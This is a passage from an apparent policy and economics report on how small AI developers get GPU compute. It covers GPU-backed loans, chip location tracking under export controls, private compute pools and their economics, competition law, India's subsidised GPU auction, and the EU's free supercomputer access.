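A developer can borrow against its GPUs, which the lender can seize and sell if the developer stops paying. The lender therefore cares about the resale price as much as the borrower does. Suppose it lends 70% of the price of a ₹2.5 crore server, a share at the low end of what neoclouds typically borrow, and the developer repays the principal evenly over three years. After 18 months the developer still owes ₹87.5 lakh. Under the tracker's forecast, the server would be worth ₹83 lakh to ₹1.25 crore, so the sale might not cover the debt. A lender that sees this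 risk will offer a startup less than 70%, or ask for a guarantee.

Lenders have a precedent in Bitcoin mining, where miners spread the cost of their machines over five years although one estimate put the machines' economic life at 16 months, according to DSHR's Blog's *Depreciation* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *GPU depreciation could be the next big crisis coming for AI hyperscalers* warns that many owners could try to sell old GPUs at once. The GPU broker Ornn is working on a product that could help, "residual value protection", which uses market estimates of what GPUs will be worth years ahead, according to a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn*.

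Venture investors disagree about whether startups should take on this risk. Will Poole of Capria Ventures told Mint that models change every week and token prices keep falling, so startups should buy compute on demand. Ashish Taneja of growX ventures told Rediff that most startups building applications should rent, because any hardware they bought could be out of date before they find a market. Kushal Bhagia of All In Capital thinks companies should move to dedicated rented GPUs at $10–20 million in annual recurring revenue, and that owning makes sense only above $50–100 million.

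Buying chips makes the most sense for companies with steady work. Juspay runs about 95% of its AI-assisted coding on open models and GPUs it controls, and says the same work could cost five to ten times as much from the leading AI laboratories as on rented GPUs. It pays for its GPUs from its own cash flow, so it does not have to persuade a venture fund to finance them. Buying is riskier for a startup, because a slump in AI could cut its revenue and the value of its servers at the same time.

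### What the supplier can see after delivery

A seller can do most of its checks before it ships the chips. In *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, the law firm Morrison Foerster advises suppliers to verify that a buyer has a real business and the power, cooling and space to run them. A small developer that uses colocation may therefore have to show its hosting contract. The firm also recommends contracts that give suppliers audit rights and require customers to cooperate with government checks.

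Once the server is running, the seller normally cannot see what it does or switch it off. A warranty claim may reveal where the machine is, but only when something breaks. The colocation provider knows where the machine is and can cut its power, but cannot see what software it runs. The seller can learn more only if the chip sends information back.

Location verification is one way to do that. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the most discussed method. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip at most about 1,000 kilometers away. Network delays mean the chip is closer than that, so the method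 can only narrow its location to a region.

Nvidia introduced software of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. It began as an optional program that customers install themselves, as TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes, and it also monitors GPU health. According to Converge Digest, it is free, its code is open, and it can read data from the server but not change the server's settings. Wccftech reported that Nvidia had confirmed there was no kill switch.

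On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said that it would make the software compulsory for some AI cloud companies outside the United States and would inspect sites after delivery. The software then covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said what happens to a company that refuses. The announcement covers AI cloud companies, so a developer that buys one server for its own use can apparently still choose whether to use the software.

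The Chip Security Act, which may soon become US law, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026) in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*. On December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defense bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, but had not yet voted on the final version of this one.

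A March 2026 version of the act, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require tracking software on exported chips and let it accept periodic site audits instead. Rehman objects that inspections work only if they come at random or at very short notice.

The industry's main objection is technical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this.

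Even a reliable location report would not show who is using the chip, since they may be connecting from another country, or what they are training. The act also would not let anyone disable a chip found in the wrong place. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a license to operate and to verify it before connecting. A seller could then keep some control over a chip it had sold, but a small developer's server might stop working if its license lapsed or the check failed.

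## Shared clusters and group buying among private developers

Small developers can also form a pool to share one cluster or buy through one body, the pool operator. Gajewski and Conrad (2023), who founded San Francisco Compute that year, proposed a pool for startups training large models. The group would buy one cluster with a bank loan instead of each startup renting a small one. A scheduler, software that assigns jobs to GPUs, would divide the cluster's time according to each startup's ownership share and give idle GPUs to whoever could use them. A startup could use 512 GPUs for a week instead of 128 for a month, and so have its model sooner. Members could leave with one or two months' notice.

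The founders had found a possible source of 512 H100s and hoped to charge about $1.75 per GPU-hour. At that target price, members would have paid 35–49% less than the $2.70–3.40 charged on one-year contracts in the first half of 2023.

A pool like this can save money by ordering in volume, turning a long contract into short rentals, giving lenders more than one customer to rely on, and needing fewer GPUs because its members don't all use them at the same time. Most published figures on these savings come from companies that run or fund pools.

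### Volume discounts

The venture capital firm a16z set up a program called Oxygen to find compute for the companies it funds. *How GPU Access Helps Startups Be Agile* (Midha and Harris, 2024) reports that during the 2023 shortage, startups had to sign three-year contracts to get the hourly price that six-month contracts had offered a few months earlier. One a16z company had a signed contract for GPUs, but the provider told it at the last minute to wait another three months because a bigger customer had offered three times as much. a16z had about 550 companies in its portfolio, so it could negotiate as a large buyer.

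Anjney Midha, who led the program, said its startups got guaranteed capacity at prices they could not find elsewhere, but he did not give the prices. He said cloud companies cooperated because a provider that serves a startup's training runs has a good chance of later winning its inference business, which for the best companies is worth more than the training business. Such a discount depends on how promising the startups look as well as on how much they buy, so a pool of ordinary companies might not get it.

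Radical Ventures has a team that tracks GPU availability and negotiates for its startups, but it doesn't run a shared cluster. The head of the team told Hindustan Times that it had negotiated billions of dollars' worth of compute deals in five years. The startups mainly share information, which is valuable because most prices are private. A startup that used this information to move from the top to the bottom of SemiAnalysis's March 2026 price range for one-year H100 contracts would save 26%, although some of that range probably reflects differences in the contracts. In April 2026, General Catalyst, another venture capital firm, was considering both negotiating for its startups and setting up shared pools, according to Exame.

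Buyers can also pool their orders to meet a supplier's minimum, such as Microsoft's requirement of 1,000 Blackwell chips for a year. Sixteen startups that each need 64 GPUs would together reach 1,024, if Microsoft agreed to treat them as one customer. They would get access to the chips, but not necessarily a lower price.

Hospitals provide better evidence on discounts because they have bought supplies in groups for decades. In *Group Purchasing Organizations*, the US General Accounting Office (2002) compared what hospitals in one metropolitan area paid for pacemakers and safety needles. Hospitals that used a purchasing group's contract often paid more than hospitals that negotiated on their own. This was a small pilot study of two kinds of product, so it shows only that group contracts are not always cheaper.

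Craig, Grennan and Swanson (2021), in *Mergers and Marginal Costs*, studied hospitals that went further and merged. They used supply purchase records from 2009 to 2015 to compare price changes at merging hospitals with those at hospitals that did not merge. The acquired hospitals saved about 1.5% on average, and the evidence on savings for the acquirers was mixed. This result is discouraging for pools, because a merged hospital group can commit to one supplier more firmly than a loose pool can.

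Pooling worked much better in a study of medicines. In *Pooled Procurement of Drugs in Low and Middle Income Countries* (2021), Dubois, Lefouili and Straub analyzed sales of 40 important drugs in seven countries. Centralized buying by the public sector led to much lower prices, but the reduction was smaller for drugs with few suppliers.

More than 200 companies rent out GPUs, so a pool can make them compete on price. But nearly all of them depend on Nvidia, so the pool is bargaining over the neocloud's margin, not Nvidia's. In SemiAnalysis's model, a neocloud with a guaranteed five-year contract has a pretax margin of 14.8%, so even a pool that bargained all of it away would save less than 15%.

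Some investors' GPUs were cheap because the investor or a partner bore part of the cost. In 2023 the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross offered thousands of GPUs to their companies at below-market prices, and Index Ventures worked with Oracle to give startups free access to Nvidia chips, according to Observer. Because these prices were subsidized, they are weak evidence of how much pooling itself saves.

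Observer also reported that a16z was renting GPUs to startups in exchange for equity. The Information had found that the firm planned to expand its clusters to more than 20,000 GPUs. Equity can be an expensive way to pay. A startup worth $50 million that gives up an extra 1% of its shares pays $500,000, more than the $412,000 that the two-month, 120-GPU training run described earlier would cost at the one-year contract price.

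### Long contracts in short pieces

A pool operator can sign a long contract and rent the GPUs out for shorter periods. In SemiAnalysis's model, a GB300 rents for about $4.00 per GPU-hour on a six-year contract and $6.75 on a one-year contract. If an operator signs for six years, keeps the GPUs rented 95% of the time and takes 10% of what members pay, it has to charge about $4.68 per GPU-hour, 31% less than the one-year price.

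In return, the operator takes on a risk, because it owes $4.00 an hour for six years whether or not anyone rents the GPUs. If short rentals elsewhere fall below $4.68 in the third year, members can leave for a cheaper provider while the operator still has to pay. Cloud companies know about this risk. Evan Conrad of San Francisco Compute told Latent Space that CoreWeave had done well because it sold locked-in long contracts and very little short-term capacity.

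His own company, San Francisco Compute, learned about the risk early. It began as an AI laboratory and avoided bankruptcy by selling GPU clusters, according to Metacast's *SF Compute* (2025). It has since become a marketplace. Outside investors finance its long contracts, and buyers can sublease time they do not need, according to eWeek's *SF Compute Raises $40M to Build Marketplace for AI Compute Capacity*. The company takes about 10% of each transaction. Reservations range from one server for an hour to thousands of servers for several years, and customers can see standing offers to buy and sell, according to AI Engineer's *SF Compute*. A developer can therefore compare its prices with those of other providers, which is rarely possible with an investor's private cluster.

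Y Combinator's cluster targets the same gap between long and short contracts. The accelerator opened it in July 2026 with Together AI, a GPU cloud company, after one of its startups could not find 120 GPUs for two months. Together AI (2026) says many startups have less cash than the upfront cost of securing two years of compute. On the cluster, they can rent GPUs for short periods at what the company calls long-term rates. If those rates matched the one-year H100 price of March 2026, the 120-GPU job would cost about 30% less than at the median posted rate.

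However, Together AI has not published the rates, so outsiders cannot check the saving. In the announcement, the company also did not say whether it or Y Combinator would bear the loss if startups stopped renting. Each startup reserves GPUs through Together AI's website and has its own billing, so Together AI deals directly with the startups. The cluster was full on the day of the announcement. A full cluster is cheaper to run per hour of use, but a startup that needs GPUs at short notice may have to wait.

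Short rentals are useful even without a discount because startups find it hard to predict how much compute they will need. Zach Bratun-Glennon of Gradient Ventures told Hindustan Times that buying too much compute could bankrupt a company, while buying too little could slow its growth and leave users unhappy. Some startups overestimated demand and had to resell their leftover capacity. In a pool, the operator has to find the next user, and it is probably better at this than a startup selling spare GPUs for the first time.

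### Shared credit

Lenders want a customer that will pay for five years, but most startups raise enough money for about 18 months at a time, according to *Investing in Volta* (Raghuram and Xu, 2026). In principle, startups could make up for this by guaranteeing one another's rent.

Suppose sixteen startups share a cluster equally and each has a 10% chance of failing in any year. A provider that rents to only one of them has a 10% chance of losing its customer that year. If the sixteen set up a reserve large enough to pay four members' rent for a year, it runs out only if at least five fail in that year, which has a probability of about 1.7% if the failures are independent.

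The reserve ties up a quarter of each member's annual rent, and members get back any money left unspent. By comparison, cloud companies often want as much as 30% of a multiyear contract in advance, which on a two-year contract is 60% of a year's rent. Over five years, six or seven of the sixteen startups would fail on average, so the operator would need to keep finding replacements.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the startups fail independently. Startups that depend on the same investors and sell to similar customers are likely to fail together, in a slump that would also push down GPU rents. A lender would therefore treat sixteen AI startups as much riskier than the calculation implies.

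Volta, a neocloud founded in 2026, arranges outside credit support, equity and debt for each data center so that customers do not each need to find a guarantor with a top credit rating, according to Raghuram and Xu, whose firm a16z co-led an investment in Volta. The company raised $300 million from investors, and the asset manager Azora arranged another $5 billion in financing, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia and Dell back AI cloud startup Volta at a $2.4bn valuation*.

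Volta's investors present it as a neocloud for startups, but its first big contract, worth $10 billion over six years, is with a company that The Next Web calls a leading AI developer. Volta declined to name the company. The contract shows that Volta can finance a data center without a guarantee from a hyperscaler or Nvidia, but it is still unknown whether lenders would accept a group of small startups in place of that one large customer.

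*Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes Nvidia's backstop for neoclouds, which could help startups without the need for a pool. But Nvidia reportedly paused parts of the program within weeks over concerns about antitrust scrutiny, according to *The GPU Access Problem Nvidia Can't Solve Alone*, an opinion piece from Forward Future. Critics quoted by The Next Web worry that when suppliers finance their own customers, a fall in demand for AI could hurt all of them at once.

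### Uneven demand

Research needs many GPUs for a short time and then few. Midha, who left a16z to found a pool operator called AMP, said on the Odd Lots episode *Anjney Midha's Plan to Radically Lower the Price of Compute* (2026) that laboratories rent enough GPUs for their peaks and leave many idle between them. A pool can rent fewer GPUs in total than its members would separately, because their peaks often come at different times.

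The size of this effect depends on how closely the members' demands move together. Suppose sixteen teams each need 64 GPUs on average, with a standard deviation of 32, and each wants enough to meet its needs 95% of the time. If demand follows a normal distribution, each team needs its average plus 1.65 standard deviations (64 + 1.65 × 32), or about 117 GPUs, so sixteen separate clusters need 1,869 GPUs in total.

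For a pool of *n* such teams, the number of GPUs is

*n* × 64 + 1.65 × 32 × √(*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*))

where *r* is the correlation between any two teams' demands. It is 0 if the demands are independent and 1 if they rise and fall in step. With sixteen independent teams, the square root is 4, and the pool needs 1,024 + 211 = 1,235 GPUs. With a correlation of 0.5, the square root is about 11.7 and the pool needs 1,640. The last column of the table assumes a rent of $2.35 for every GPU-hour, used or not.

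| Arrangement | GPUs needed | Reduction | Average share in use | Cost per GPU-hour used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen separate clusters | 1,869 | – | 55% | $4.29 |
| One pool, independent demands | 1,235 | 34% | 83% | $2.83 |
| One pool, correlation of 0.5 | 1,640 | 12% | 62% | $3.76 |

With a correlation of 1, the pool saves nothing. The calculation also assumes that all teams are the same size, that any GPU suits any job, and that moving a job adds no overhead. Real demand is probably less regular than a normal distribution, since a team may need no GPUs for weeks and then 500 at once.

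With a 95% target, each team with its own cluster runs short 5% of the time. If the sixteen teams' demands are independent, at least one team is short 56% of the time. A pooled cluster with the same target is short only 5% of the time, but several teams may then have to wait at once.

A scheduler determines who waits for GPUs. Gajewski and Conrad's example of 512 GPUs for a week shows why waiting can be worthwhile. Suppose four startups own the GPUs equally, and on the same day each wants to start a job that would take four weeks on its own 128. If they take turns using the whole cluster, they finish after one, two, three and four weeks. The last finishes no later than it would have alone, and the average time falls from four weeks to two and a half.

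This assumes that a job runs four times as fast on four times as many GPUs. The real gain is smaller because the GPUs spend more time exchanging data. The last startup also sees no results for three weeks, which is a problem if it needs early results to find mistakes.

AMP guarantees each laboratory a base amount of compute and lets it use more for short periods. In Latent Space's *The Professor of Outputmaxxing*, Midha compares AMP to an electricity grid operator serving a steel factory that needs extra power at night and a shoe mill that needs it during the day. He also describes a Google system in which teams spent credits to prioritize their jobs, and the scheduler could interrupt a job for a more important one. His interviewer objected that Google's internal market had made it hard to concentrate resources on one big project, and had led the company to miss the rise of GPT models. Concentrating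 resources would be even harder for a pool of independent companies, because nobody can order the other members to give way.

AMP's founding members do different work. Periodic Labs looks for new materials, ElevenLabs makes synthetic voices and Black Forest Labs generates images. Mistral, which trains language models, is also a member. Their demand for compute may well be less correlated than that of sixteen startups at the same stage of the same accelerator.

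Midha claims that AMP's software raises the share of GPUs in use from 50–60% at some laboratories to about 95%. The starting figure is close to the 55% for separate clusters in the example. Reaching 95% is hard with only a few members, because even if their demands were independent, the pool would need about 246 of the example's teams. A smaller pool would need plenty of work that can wait, such as jobs that the scheduler pauses whenever someone else needs the GPUs. Google had that kind of work, and Midha says that its GPU use was about 99%.

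He also claims that idle capacity raises the real cost of compute from $2.50 per GPU-hour to $25–28. That does not follow from the share of GPUs in use. At 50–60%, a GPU-hour rented for $2.50 costs $4.17–5.00 per hour of use, and at 95% it costs $2.63. A cost of $25–28 would mean that the laboratory got only 9–10% of what it paid for. Midha does give a figure of that size for xAI's Colossus II data center, but it measures how much of each chip's arithmetic capacity the training software uses, which pooling does not improve. If his 50–60% is right, AMP could still cut the cost per hour of use by 37–47% by raising the share in use to 95%.

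AMP's pool is also partly still planned. In May 2026, Midha told Sources that thousands of chips were running and that several hundred megawatts would come online by the end of the year (*The 'AI Coachella' prof's plan for the data center backlash*). AMP's *Key Facts and Figures*, from the same month, lists 200 megawatts, enough for roughly 96,000 GB300s. Midha also co-founded National Compute, which combines capacity from several providers and charges users only for what they use. It aims for 2 gigawatts by 2030 and has allocated 750 megawatts so far, according to Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*.

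### Where pools break down

Members of a shared cluster can all need GPUs at the same time. Researchers submitting to the same conference share a deadline, and startups in one accelerator program present to investors on the same day. When a strong new open model comes out, many teams want to fine-tune it immediately. An operator can reduce this problem by choosing members in different fields or keeping spare GPUs. Gajewski and Conrad estimated that keeping 10% more capacity than the members needed would raise the hourly price by 10%.

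The operator's fee matters most when members' demands are correlated. If the operator keeps 10% of what members pay, the saving in the sixteen-team example falls from 34% to 27% when demands are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 12% to less than 3%, and above about 0.6 the members would be better off on their own. AMP provides compute at cost to the companies in its venture fund and resells the excess at what Sources quotes as "a modest profit".

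Members can also leave or go bankrupt. Suppose that four of the sixteen independent teams leave the pool of 1,235 GPUs and the operator finds no replacements. The other twelve need only 951 GPUs but still have to pay for all 1,235. Each pays for 103 GPUs instead of 77, which is still fewer than the 117 it would need alone. If six leave, each of the remaining ten pays for about 124, which is more than if it had never joined.

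Members have the most reason to leave when GPUs are cheap elsewhere, which is also when replacement members are hardest to find. A longer notice period would protect the pool but make it less useful to startups that want flexibility. Gajewski and Conrad planned to put the cluster into a separate company so that the startups would survive if that company failed. That moves the risk to the bank, which would probably charge more or ask for guarantees.

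Startups in an investor's pool depend on the investor for both money and compute. Luma AI planned to use about 3,000 of a16z's GPUs, and its chief executive told The Information that it chose the firm as an investor largely because of those GPUs. A startup in that position may find it harder to turn down the investor's terms in its next funding round. An investor that owns shares in two companies may also have to decide which gets GPUs first. Midha says he sits on seven boards, and AMP both invests in laboratories and supplies them with compute. Developers without such an investor cannot join these pools.

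In a shortage, a pool helps its members mainly by getting them GPUs, because providers with waiting lists have little reason to give discounts. AMP had expected plenty of spare capacity by the end of 2026, but by June Midha said it was "all gone". Founders who had raised billions of dollars were asking him for 50 servers. Exame reported that many startups' two- and three-year cloud contracts were also running out that spring, which put the providers in a stronger position.

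A pool that signed its contract before the shortage can still be cheap. One that paid $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 could have charged its members 28% less than the market price in March 2026. But a single startup that signed in October would have saved just as much, and both would have paid more than the market price if prices had fallen.

### Competition law

Members of a pool may be competitors, so an agreement to buy together can fall under competition law. The EU and the United States generally allow companies to buy jointly and openly, but they prohibit secret agreements about what each company will pay.

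The European Commission's *Horizontal Guidelines* (2023) explain how the EU treaty's ban on anticompetitive agreements applies to joint purchasing. A purchasing group openly negotiates with suppliers on behalf of its members. If companies instead secretly agree on prices or other terms and then deal with the supplier separately, they form a buyer cartel, which the Commission treats as a restriction of competition without having to show its effects.

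The Commission considers a genuine purchasing group unlikely to have market power if its members together have no more than 15% of the market in which they buy and no more than 15% of the market in which they sell. A group above either limit is not automatically illegal, but it needs a closer assessment. A pool of 1,235 GPUs is far below the buying limit, since a single contract in that market can cover 24,000. The selling limit could matter more, because two startups may together have most of the sales in a narrow field, such as software for one medical specialty.

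The Commission also worries that companies that share most of their costs can more easily coordinate the prices they charge. This could apply to AI startups, some of which have spent over 80% of their initial funding on GPUs. A shared cluster's schedule can also reveal that a competitor is about to train a large model, so the operator should collect its members' plans without passing them on.

US law relies more on court decisions. In *Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar* (1948), the Supreme Court held that sugar refiners had broken the law by agreeing on what they would pay farmers for sugar beets. But in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), it recognized that a purchasing cooperative can make a market more competitive. A cooperative that bought office supplies for retailers had expelled a member, and the Court held that the expulsion was not automatically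 illegal because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something its competitors needed.

The US antitrust agencies once gave purchasing groups clearer limits. In 1996 guidance written for health care, the agencies said they would normally not challenge a group that bought less than 35% of the total sales of a product, if each member spent less than 20% of its revenue on the product. Many AI startups would have failed the second test, since their compute can cost more than their revenue. The Justice Department withdrew this guidance in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission followed in July. In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, without replacing them.

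Under the 1985 decision, a small pool can probably choose its members freely while other compute is available. Its choice would be harder to defend if it controlled the only affordable GPUs during a shortage and turned away a competitor of its members.

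## Public compute pools for small developers

Small developers without an investor that owns a cluster can apply to a public pool, in which a government obtains compute and allocates it to companies and researchers. In India, private cloud companies rent out GPUs at prices set by auction, and the government pays part of the bill. The European Union and its member states own supercomputers and let small companies use them for free.

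### India's auction

The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.1 billion; a crore is 10 million). Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026) lists ₹4,563 crore of that budget for compute.

The mission asks cloud companies to bid a price per GPU-hour for each type of chip. Other companies must match the lowest bid, known as L1, to take part. According to MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025), a parliamentary answer from India's technology ministry, companies had offered 14,517 GPUs at L1 prices by March 2025, against a target of 10,000. The average lowest bid was ₹115 per GPU-hour. More companies could join every quarter if they matched or undercut the existing prices. The mission buys few GPUs itself, although it has ordered one large system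 for a government data center in Delhi.

The average covers very different chips. In May 2025, the lowest on-demand bids were ₹57.60 for Intel's Gaudi 2, ₹153 for the H100 and ₹323 for the B200, according to MeitY's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). Some bids look odd, such as one company's offer of a single H200 for ₹140 an hour but two for ₹680. In October 2026, Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) put the H100 at around ₹140 and the average still at about ₹115.

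The government then pays up to 40% of an approved user's bill, which reduces the average price to ₹69. Ministers usually quote a subsidized price of about ₹65, as in a March 2026 statement reported by IANS (2026). But an H100 costs ₹84 after a 40% subsidy on ₹140, so a startup that budgeted ₹65 would underestimate its H100 bill by almost a quarter.

Companies that train foundation models (large general-purpose models) may get more help. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reported that the government would pay their entire compute bill. But for Sarvam, the best-known of these companies, the website veda.ng, relaying Indian press reports, says the state would pay only 40%, or ₹98.68 crore of a ₹246.71 crore bill for 4,096 H100s over six months.

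In return, the government would receive debt that could convert into a 1–2% stake in Sarvam. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports a funding round that valued the company at $1.5 billion. At that valuation, the stake would be worth $15–30 million, more than the subsidy of roughly $10 million. Startups can therefore end up giving up equity for public compute, much as they do for GPUs from some venture capital firms.

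### How much of the saving is subsidy

An Indian startup saves money because the lowest bid is below the market price and because the state pays part of that bid. The table shows the two savings separately for one H100-hour. It uses the market prices from earlier sections and converts the 2025 dollar price at ₹87 to the dollar.

| Market price used for comparison | Market price | Lowest bid | Price after 40% subsidy | Saving from the bid | Saving from the subsidy |
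|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International on-demand, October 2025 | ₹191–261 | ₹153 | ₹92 | ₹38–108 | ₹61 |
| Indian 12-month rental, October 2026 | ₹219 | ₹140 | ₹84 | ₹79 | ₹56 |
| Indian on-demand, December 2026 | ₹379–596 | ₹140 | ₹84 | ₹239–456 | ₹56 |

In 2025 the two effects were similar in size. On-demand users paid about the same price through the auction as customers elsewhere paid on one-year contracts, $1.45–1.95 (₹126–170). By late 2026 the bids accounted for most of the saving, mainly because market prices had risen and the bids had not.

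The bids also probably do not show what joint purchasing can achieve in the long run. The early rounds apparently did not guarantee bidders any sales, so the low prices came from competition between them and perhaps from hopes of large orders that did not arrive. Officials told Business Standard that the companies now need to find "the right commercial value" for their GPUs. At the companies' request, the government is likely to encourage them to sell capacity worldwide at higher commercial rates, which would help them stay profitable until Indian demand grows.

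Selling abroad could make things worse for Indian startups, since a company that can rent out an H100 at the market price has little reason to keep it available for someone paying ₹140. In the latest bidding round, the government addresses this by buying five years of time on 10,000 new GPUs from the winning companies and allocating it to users as they apply. One official said the guaranteed sales would also help the companies attract investors.

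The state thus takes on the risk of unused GPUs, as the operator of a private pool does. If it pays for every hour, it will buy 438 million GPU-hours at ₹115 each, or about ₹5,040 crore, which is more than the mission's whole compute budget. Users who pay 60% of the price would cover ₹3,020 crore of this if they used every hour, but only about ₹600 crore if they used a fifth of them.

### Applying for GPUs in India

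A startup registers on the IndiaAI portal with a government digital identity and uploads proof of eligibility. After an official verifies the documents, the startup submits a proposal that describes its technical approach, the expected impact, and the services it wants, with their estimated cost. It can ask for a subsidy in the same request. If the request is approved, the startup pays the cloud company directly for whatever the subsidy doesn't cover.

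Requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run an eight-GPU server for 26 days, get automatic approval, according to IndiaAI. But the Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a research center at the Indian Institute of Science, says that only users who pay the full bid price can avoid the project committee, and that startups among them still need clearance from a government startup center. The committee reviews every request for a subsidy, considering the project's clarity, national importance and social benefit, and the team's experience.

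The committee takes requests from the 1st to the 25th of each month and publishes its decisions around the 10th of the next. A startup that applies on March 25 waits about 16 days, while one that misses the deadline by a day waits about 45. The subsidy for a job of 5,000 H100-hours is ₹280,000, or about $2,900, so a startup with several engineers on its payroll might reasonably decide not to wait for it.

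### Why so many GPUs are idle

By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for a total of 9.318 million subsidized GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). In March the pool had 38,231 GPUs, so the approved time equals about ten days of the whole pool running constantly. The Tribune's *Indias data centre capacity grows over four-fold to 1,575 MW since 2020* (2026) gives a later count of more than 45,000 GPUs, which reduces the figure to under nine days.

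The official total of 9.318 million GPU-hours is almost certainly incomplete. Sarvam's reported 4,096 GPUs would use about 18 million GPU-hours in six months, nearly twice the total for all 237 projects. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* also lists ₹1,326 crore in allocated subsidies. Divided by the official total, that is more than ₹1,400 per GPU-hour, ten times the full hourly price of an H100. The total may exclude foundation models, in which case the ten days apply only to the smaller projects.

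Counts of GPUs in use also point to weak demand. In figures that veda.ng attributes to the Economic Times, cloud companies had committed 33,099 GPUs, the mission had assigned 12,638 of them, and users were running 7,418, or 22% of those committed. In February 2026, Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* counted 15,114 in use out of around 40,000, though this may include GPUs allocated to users but not running. Rhodium Group, a research firm, reported in October that nearly 80% were unused, according to Financial Express. Some of the committed GPUs may not have been installed yet, so the share of installed GPUs sitting idle could be smaller.

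A senior official told Business Standard that there was not enough demand for GPUs in India yet. The IndiaAI Mission had also used only 32% of its funds for the financial year by the end of December 2025, according to Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Misses Fellowship Targets and Faces Budget Cuts, Reveals Parliamentary Panel*. The ministry told the parliamentary panel that it was following a "calibrated implementation approach".

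In other explanations, the scheme is more at fault. Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) lists slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money as reasons for the underuse. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research center, argues that the subsidy replaces a financial barrier with an administrative one, because the state has to vet applicants to limit waste.

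The service may also be a poor fit for many startups. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, said in *India's AI compute race* that a seven-day limit on leases makes fine-tuning risky, and that founders want predictable access more than cheaper compute. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, said many of the GPUs are better suited to inference than to training large models, and called for firm guarantees of reliability.

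Rhodium's explanation is that India has few companies that need such a pool. Most Indian AI startups build applications on established cloud platforms and do not train models, while the large IT companies prefer global clouds. *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (Kawale and Srivastav, 2026) quotes an investor who says that early-stage startups get enough cloud credits to make compute affordable for the first year. While credits cover their compute, startups have little reason to use the pool for its 40% discount.

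But the same investor says getting access to compute is a problem. An idle pool does not help a company that needs to own its GPUs, or a startup that cannot move its product to a new cloud for a week at a time. Demand for this pool can therefore be weak even when GPUs are scarce. IANS reports that of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 76 came from startups and other small companies and 78 came from government bodies.

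### Europe's free supercomputers

Through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the EU and participating countries buy and run supercomputers together. Its AI Factories are centers that offer time on these machines and technical support. Small and medium-sized AI companies can use the AI Factories for free for innovation, according to *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories* from LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. Other industrial users can pay for what they use.

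Small companies can apply for three levels of access.

| Level | Amount of compute | Longest allocation | How the decision works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small, for new users | 3 months | First come, first served; access within 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | First come, first served; approval within 4 working days |
| Large Scale | More than 50,000 GPU-hours | 1 year | Competitive evaluation after either of two monthly deadlines |

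Applicants for Playground access submit a short description, and staff check only that the applicant is eligible and the job is technically suitable, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025). Proposals do not compete with each other. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* describes a similar process for users with some supercomputer experience, with expert support from the center that hosts the job. At both levels, a company can use only one system at a time.

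The Fast Lane limit of 50,000 GPU-hours is enough to run about 23 GPUs continuously for three months. At the March 2026 one-year H100 price of $2.35 per GPU-hour, that compute would cost about $117,500. This is generous for fine-tuning, but the startup that wanted 120 GPUs for two months would reach the limit in 17 days, so it would have to apply for Large Scale access.

EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* sets no upper limit on GPU-hours for Large Scale projects, but they compete for a limited share of time on the machines. In June 2025, the ADR Association (2025), a European AI and robotics industry group, said industrial innovation could receive up to 30% of EuroHPC's own access time. Winners of certain awards from the European Innovation Council, an EU funding body, skip the evaluation and get priority.

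Small companies pay nothing, so their entire saving is a subsidy. Governments may pay less for supercomputers by buying them together, but this affects taxpayers rather than users. For small jobs, a company can use the EU's Playground within two working days, while an Indian startup that wants a subsidy waits at least two weeks.

### The United States and California

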